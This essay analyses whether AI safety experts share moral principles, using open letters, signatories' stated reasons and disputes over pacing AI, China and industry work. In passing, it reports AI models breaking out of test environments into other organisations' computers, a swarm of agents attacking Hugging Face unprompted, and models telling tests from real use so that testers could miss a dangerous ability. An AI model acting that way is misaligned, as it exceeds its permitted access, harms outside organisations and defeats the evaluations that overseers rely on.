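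On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries published a letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Some models had recently broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The experts, quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, recommend that developers at first keep such models off outside networks and that an international body set standards for giving them more access. They also recommend that developers report containment failures to this body and that the public eventually learn of them.

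The signatories think this publicity is necessary for "learning and accountability". The word "accountability" suggests a moral principle, that a company owes the public an explanation if it loses control of a dangerous system. A manager could agree that every failure teaches something and still reject that principle, because she would rather share the lessons privately with other companies.

According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign the call. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He disagrees with the signatories about causes but may share all of their values.

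### How specific the principles are

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, contains the most specific principle. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This principle rules out systems that several leading AI companies say they intend to build.

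The two conditions express different moral ideas. An engineer who cared only about safety would see no need for public support once scientists agreed that a machine was safe. To sign sincerely, she would have to believe that the public is entitled to refuse it anyway.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared a month earlier, commits its signatories to much less. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which the organisers define as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The organisers give examples, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they endorse no particular line, so two signatories could still disagree about every one. They deliberately left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to stop most heads of state from signing.

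Experts sometimes use the word "principle" for things that aren't moral beliefs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists principles such as "Interruptibility" and "Human Oversight", which look more like engineering requirements. A company may want an off switch only because a runaway system would be expensive. Support for human oversight could rest on the belief that people have a right to govern themselves, but it could also come from someone who just wants reliable software.

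British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, a July 2026 statement on AI and nuclear weapons, is unusual because it includes something like a justification for its position. It ends with Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." But following even this appeal means putting aside other convictions, much as Maritain's colleagues agreed on a list of rights without asking why.

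| Text | Who signed | Principle stated | Reason given | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction statement (2023)** | Hundreds of researchers, executives and others | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Only a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war | What to give up for it |
| **IDAIS statements (2023–2026)** | Senior scientists from China and the West | States should cooperate to prevent disaster | The threat is common to all states | Whether states owe this to anyone or only stand to gain |
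| **Singapore Consensus (2025, 2026)** | A committee and contributors from several countries | Mainly technical ones, such as interruptibility | Safe deployment and operation | Whether human oversight is a right or a safeguard |
| **Call for red lines (2025)** | More than 300 public figures and 90 organisations | Some uses and behaviours of AI are never permissible | Pandemics, manipulation, unemployment, rights violations, loss of control | Which uses and behaviours |
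| **Superintelligence statement (2025)** | More than 71,000 people | Nobody should develop superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | Loss of freedom, dignity and control; possible extinction | How much agreement and support is enough |
| **International AI Safety Report (2026)** | Nobody; more than 100 experts contributed | None | None | What governments should do |
| **Pacing the Frontier (2026)** | 1,171 company employees in one count | Society may need the option to slow AI down | AI could outrun human understanding and control | When to use the option |
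| **Containment letter (October 2026)** | 463 experts | Developers should answer publicly for failures of containment | Learning and accountability | The detailed standards, which a new body would set |

### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it creates. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and its advisory panel endorses no policy.

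The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The ozone experts faced much the same choice and favoured acting before there was proof, whereas the report leaves the decision to governments.

The report can show that experts share causal beliefs without showing that they share principles. For example, according to the report, AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Two readers who accept this may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One may want companies to hold back new models, while the other may want hospitals to have them quickly, with close monitoring, because patients are dying in the meantime.

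The report is imperfect evidence even of its contributors' causal beliefs, because it states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But it does show that people with different concerns could produce a common account of the evidence. The writing group included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charlotte Stix, who have each written about the division between AI safety and AI ethics.

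The lack of recommendations does not show that the contributors have no common principle, since governments asked them for a summary of the science. Bengio and two of the senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have called for particular policies elsewhere.

### People who signed the same text for different reasons

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a Future of Life Institute press release (Hardin, 2026), quotes several signatories of the superintelligence statement. Russell cited the "significant chance" of human extinction that the developers acknowledge. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity" and wanted AI to serve dignity and justice. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

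If scientists found a reliable way to control superintelligence and most voters wanted it built, Russell's stated objection would disappear. Robinson might still think that superintelligence would leave people with less dignity. Moore might still think it wrong to create, though he doesn't say whether he considers it immoral apart from the danger. Under the text all three signed, the prohibition could then end, but Robinson and Moore might still want to keep it.

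Russell is the only AI safety expert of the three, so their differences reflect the breadth of the coalition more than disagreement among experts. But experts also described the statement differently. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an AI researcher, said in the press release that experts "want to ban" a race to superintelligence. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

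The personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* come from people who work on AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Christian Ryan of Anthropic appealed to "the liberties of the free world" and to everyone's prosperity. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

These reasons could lead to different advice. If the only workable plan gave an authoritarian government a share in controlling the world's AI chips, Gao might accept it for the sake of survival, while Ryan might think it sacrificed too much freedom. Each may also hold the other's reasons, since a short comment has little room for everything a person cares about.

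All three might accept a common principle, that people should decide deliberately how fast AI develops instead of leaving the pace to competition. An economist who agreed with all of their forecasts could still reject the principle because she trusts competing companies more than she trusts governments. The principle would therefore be specific enough for the middle reading. But it is a reconstruction from three comments, and only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had left a comment.

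### Why a signature is weak evidence

The organisers of a statement usually want as many signatures as possible, so they have a reason to remove anything people might dispute. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to one short sentence to avoid disagreement. It also said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Such a statement can show that concern is widespread, but the organisers may have removed the words that would have revealed differences in the signatories' values.

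The best evidence of what signatories think is an earlier, longer text, the letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also stated a clear principle, that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

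For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought both the letter's request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous respondent had not read all of it.

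Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe. Many wanted to attract the attention of regulators, developers or the public. James Koppel worried most about existential risk, while Vardi wanted people to deal with present dangers. Others mentioned fraud, propaganda, weapons and lost jobs.

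The paper is not peer-reviewed and its sample is small, but the interviewees approved what the students wrote about them. Some signatories did not hold the letter's principle, so attributing it to everyone who signed would be a mistake.

The respondents did agree that AI development was moving too fast. A few gave a reason that sounds like a shared principle. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI systems with rewards, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build bridges doesn't just build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the industry's approach "bad engineering". Haas distinguished an epistemic community's principles from a profession's general code, and the principle behind these remarks could be either. These respondents might object to AI companies as they would to any careless builder, or they might think that AI requires more caution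 than a bridge does.

Signing also requires very little of signatories. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety checked signatories by email or personal contact. This establishes that a professor signed, but not that she would turn down a grant because she had signed.

Some signatories may even benefit commercially from signing. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, since executives were among those who signed it. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Commercial motives could have influenced *Pacing the Frontier* too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company feels able to slow down alone. An executive who worries about falling behind would benefit if everybody had to slow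 down together, whether or not he thought the race was wrong. His signature wouldn't show whether he signed out of self-interest, sincere belief or both.

Organisations' signatures are even harder to interpret. A trade union institute, a Christian leaders' group and the campaign group Pause AI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Their leaders presumably agreed with it, but a union's staff or members may not have.

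### What would strengthen it

A signatory's stated reason for signing helps readers identify what the signatory believes, particularly if the organisers didn't select it for publicity. Readers can learn more from Gao's comment than from his name alone, because the comment shows which outcome he most wants to avoid.

Signing a statement is stronger evidence of belief when the signatory risks losing something by it. Almost all of the statements in the table ask someone else to act, usually governments. Belfield describes an exception from 2018, when 50 researchers learned that a centre at KAIST, a South Korean university, was working with an arms company. They pledged to boycott all collaboration with the university until it ruled out work on autonomous weapons, and any of them could have lost a colleague or a joint project. In 2015, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter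 about such weapons without having to give anything up. The boycott is better evidence of its signatories' conviction than the letter is, but it involved far fewer people.

Leaving a job is usually a bigger sacrifice than joining a boycott. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The resignation is good evidence that the concern was serious, but weaker evidence of which value motivated it, because "civilizational stakes" could refer to eight billion deaths, the loss of future generations or the end of human self-government.

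Consistent conduct over several years also makes a signature more credible. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and signed the London declaration in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the call for red lines and *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone may sign one statement as a favour to a friend, but that is a less likely explanation for repeated signatures.

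Because some scientists signed repeatedly, the eight texts in the table aren't separate samples of expert opinion. Bengio signed or helped to lead seven of the eight projects, all except the one for company employees, and Hinton and Russell also appear repeatedly. A reader who counted each text as a separate sample would mistake repeated signatures from a few well-known scientists for agreement among many.

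## Where AI safety experts' different values lead to different advice

Giving advice often forces an expert to choose between two things she cares about, which signing a statement seldom does. In 2025 and 2026, people who worry about AI disagreed publicly about how fast companies should develop it, whether to work for those companies, which harms to tackle first and how to deal with China.

People can disagree about policy without disagreeing about values. To check whether two experts' values differ, we can ask whether they would still give different advice if they agreed on every relevant probability, including how likely a catastrophe is, how much each policy would reduce the risk, and what other companies and governments would do. If their advice would then match, they disagree about facts, and may share a principle but differ over how to serve it. If their advice would still differ, they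 either hold different principles or give the same principle different weight.

### What a year's delay is worth

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose advanced AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, but might also kill everyone. Companies could release it now or wait a year while researchers make it safer. Assume also that every life counts equally.

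The first expert counts only people now alive. By her count, a year's delay loses 60 million lives, while each percentage point it takes off the risk saves 80 million lives on average, which is 1 percent of 8 billion. She accepts the delay only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points (60/80).

The second expert also counts future generations. Suppose he expects another 80 billion people to live if humanity survives. Each percentage point of extinction risk is then worth 880 million lives, so a cut of about 0.07 points is enough for him.

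| Cut in risk from a year's delay | Lives saved, counting people now alive | Lives saved, counting future people too | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 160 million | 1,760 million | Both would wait |
| 0.5 points | 40 million | 440 million | Only the second would wait |
| 0.05 points | 4 million | 44 million | Neither would wait |

The experts' values lead to different advice only if the cut is between about 0.07 and 0.75 points. These thresholds depend on the assumptions, and would halve if AI prevented only half of the deaths. They are also a little lower when the starting risk is high, because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the first expert's threshold is about 0.68 points.

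*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), contains a much fuller version of the first expert's calculation. Bostrom counts only existing people and compares years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it at once is better than never launching it unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years.

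But people could also wait, and Bostrom finds that waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for no more than a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research goes quickly and mostly pointless if it hardly progresses. He expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause just before releasing it.

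Experts who count only living people can still disagree about values. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would want a much longer delay.

Counting future people makes a far bigger difference. In a note to *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. By that figure, an even smaller cut would justify a one-year delay that led to 60 million deaths. Bostrom's two papers imply thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a million, without any change in the probabilities.

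Bostrom doesn't present the 2026 calculation as his final view. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing the best timeline would require considering other important factors that he left out. A reply in the forum discussion describes the focus on existing people as one component of a more plausible moral view.

Häggström also objects on grounds of consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Two experts could agree about the risk and how much future people matter, yet disagree about whether a company may go ahead without asking. That disagreement is about principle, so the numbers in the table can't settle it.

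### How fast to develop AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

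Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and that democracies coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If two more years of work reduced the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, even the expert who counts only living people would agree to wait.

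He also took into account the harm of waiting. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he objected to the pause that others proposed in 2023 on factual grounds. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have helped little.

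In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two.

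They also differ about how much particular measures would achieve. Amodei suggested a law barring companies from using a much more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The group expects that this version would gain about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

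Most of this dispute is factual. Judging by his words, Amodei would probably want to stop if he came to believe that alignment needed ten years. But he and Lifland might still weigh the risk from AI against the deaths from delay differently. Suppose they agreed that the risk would be 2 percent after two years of slowdown and 0.5 percent after ten. The extra eight years would lead to 480 million deaths and save only 120 million of the people now alive. Amodei wants the risk to be "very small" and Lifland wants "high confidence" that AI is safe, and it's hard to tell from these phrases whether they would choose the same date.

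Some advocates of a ban also rely mainly on a forecast. Bostrom says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Under his own simple model, launching it at a 99 percent risk would be a mistake, because a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth only 14 years. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support a ban without counting future generations.

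Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he argues that slowing down is not enough: "You need to stop the car!" The analogy concerns a factual question, how close the edge is. He also demands consent, and that demand would remain even if we knew how close the danger was.

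The most outspoken opponents of a slowdown are mostly not AI safety experts. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a column on the conservative site The Blaze, makes both a factual and a value-based objection. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and the columnist thinks that because no harm followed, new warnings should require better evidence. The columnist also wants to protect Americans' "freedom to build" from foreign governments. Someone who puts that freedom first could accept Amodei's forecasts and still reject international limits.

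An expert could also oppose a pause without disagreeing with its advocates about values. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous leap in AI capabilities when it ended. Someone who cared deeply about future generations might reject a pause for these reasons, and she would then disagree with Lifland about means.

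### Whether to work inside the companies

Many AI safety experts work for companies that build the systems they fear. Amodei defends this by arguing that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

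He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. His defence therefore depends on the factual claim that Anthropic reduces the overall risk compared with a world without it, and nobody can observe that world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

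The evidence is mixed on what researchers can achieve inside AI companies. Many feel they need a company job to study the most advanced models, according to Transformer, although some employees have little more access than academics do. A former OpenAI employee told the publication that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. Researchers who disagree about whether access justifies accepting this influence on their work may still want to prevent the same catastrophe.

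The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In a newsletter introducing that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. He also points out that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

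Karpf and Amodei mostly disagree about means. Like Karpf, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and in November he proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models. If Karpf also thinks private companies have no right to make such decisions, even if they would make them well, the two may also hold different principles.

The clearest difference of principle is over whether experts should themselves work in the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Coxon had also called for pacing. He and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted something similar from the industry, but Coxon left it while Amodei stayed.

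Coxon may have thought he could do more good by warning people from outside. To test for a difference in values, suppose two researchers agree that joining a company would let either of them cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which would save 80,000 living people on average. One takes the job. The other refuses, and would refuse however useful she expected to be, because she thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill people who never accepted the risk.

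### Present harms or catastrophic ones

AI ethics and AI safety researchers compete for public attention and funding, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh attribute the tension between the two groups to different views about "the nature, salience, and tractability of AI risks". Whether people can do something about a risk (its tractability) is a factual question. How much attention it deserves (its salience) depends partly on how likely it is and partly on what one thinks matters.

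The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics can make it hard to tell whether the two sides differ in their values or in their forecasts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe critics who accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, others who dismiss AI ethics as a set of "non-grand" problems, and people who avoid the argument by treating it as a clash of personalities. These exchanges give little indication of what either side would do if it accepted the other's forecasts.

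Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million either to stop an automated system from wrongly cutting off 50,000 people's welfare payments or to fund research that would cut the risk of human extinction by one in ten million. On average, the research would save 800 people alive today. Two experts accept these figures. One recommends the research because 800 deaths seem worse to her than 50,000 lost payments. The other recommends fixing the welfare system because a public agency is already treating those people unjustly, and he thinks an injustice that is certain has a stronger claim on the money than a tiny chance of a disaster.

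The two experts disagree about how much weight to give different considerations, and perhaps about principles too. Both may believe that developers must not impose serious harm on people who have no say, but the foundation can't decide how to spend its money from that belief alone. Neither expert has to be a longtermist, since the 800 people are all alive today.

In practice, the experts might not accept the figures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast probability estimates with accounts of how institutions produce harm. A researcher who trusts only such accounts may think "one in ten million" is made up. She would then disagree with her colleague about notions of validity, and we couldn't apply the test until they agreed on which evidence to trust.

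Differences in values probably explain more of this dispute than of the other three, although the evidence is indirect. The dispute matters less when one policy reduces both kinds of harm, and Stix and Maas hoped to find such policies. It is harder to avoid when the budget is fixed.

### Staying ahead of China or agreeing limits with it

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He says a lead gives democracies room to slow down, so he values it at least partly as a means to that end. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting advanced chip sales to China and preventing Chinese developers from copying American models. He also proposed talks with China on measures ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, though he thought a pause unlikely.

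Lifland would try the agreement first. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he too would resume development, going "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He and Amodei both appear to fear Chinese dominance and to differ mainly about whether China would sign and how long the American lead would last.

Other participants also dispute facts. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems improve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination.

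A similar dispute concerns Amodei's methods. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race in which the leading country pauses while the trailing country sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the trailing country comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is true of China, telling its government about dangerous incidents might do more to end a sprint than export controls would. The controls may also make an agreement less likely. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's" AI development.

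Experts can also give different advice because they weigh the same outcomes differently. Suppose two experts agree that an AI race would bring a 10 percent risk of extinction and a 5 percent risk that an authoritarian state permanently dominates the world. They also agree that a treaty would lower the extinction risk to 6 percent but raise the domination risk to 15 percent, because that state might cheat. If the first expert thinks such domination is one-fifth as bad as extinction, she considers the race as bad as an 11 percent risk of extinction and the treaty as bad as a 9 percent risk, so she supports the treaty. If the second thinks it is half as bad, his figures are 12.5 percent for the race and 13.5 percent for the treaty, so he supports the race.

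Amodei has said a lot about how much he values democracy. In a January 2026 essay, he ruled out democracies using mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people but considered the same tools legitimate against autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. An expert who thinks propaganda is wrong whoever the target is would reject using it against autocracies even if it worked.

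National advantage can also be a goal in itself. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump's statement, "Whoever wins AI, wins". An American and a Chinese official who each wanted their own country to win could agree on every forecast and still give opposite advice. They would not share a principle, even if they used identical words. Not everyone who wants America to lead has this goal, since some would be just as content if Japan or France led.

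### When a common principle is not enough

Someone who thinks AI safety experts share a principle could reply that members of an epistemic community often disagree about means. The specialists on lead could argue for years about filters and pipes and still share their principle, and Haas would hardly have excluded them for it.

The reply works well for Amodei and Lifland. Both seem to believe that nobody should develop AI faster than people can learn to keep it safe. They mainly disagree about how long that learning will take and whether China will cooperate. The principle they share is more specific than a wish for AI to go well, since the columnist at The Blaze could accept all their forecasts and still reject it.

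The principled-beliefs criterion isn't met when experts would still disagree about what to do after settling the facts. If delaying AI by a year would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, an expert who counts only living people and one who also counts future generations would give conflicting advice. Both may say that AI should be safe, but that principle doesn't settle whether to wait. The ozone experts could put such differences aside because the benefits of controlling CFCs far exceeded the costs. With AI, tens of millions of lives can be at stake on both sides of the decision.

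Experts who share an aim can also differ in principle when one of them has a moral objection to the means. A researcher who refuses to work for an AI company may share her former colleague's aim and accept his estimate of how much good he does there. If so, calling their disagreement a dispute about means would hide a principle that only she holds.

Even when the reply succeeds, it may undermine another part of Haas's definition, the requirement that experts share causal beliefs. Experts who use the same account of AI risk but disagree about one estimate have an ordinary scientific dispute. But if they disagree about how the danger arises or what would reduce it, classifying the dispute as factual means they can still share a principle, but casts doubt on whether they share causal beliefs.

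Values can influence forecasts too. Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by ambition than by money. Someone who badly wants a pause may likewise find high estimates of risk more convincing. A researcher could guard against this by asking experts in advance what finding would change their advice. Amodei and Lifland have each partly answered that question by saying what would make them stop or resume development.
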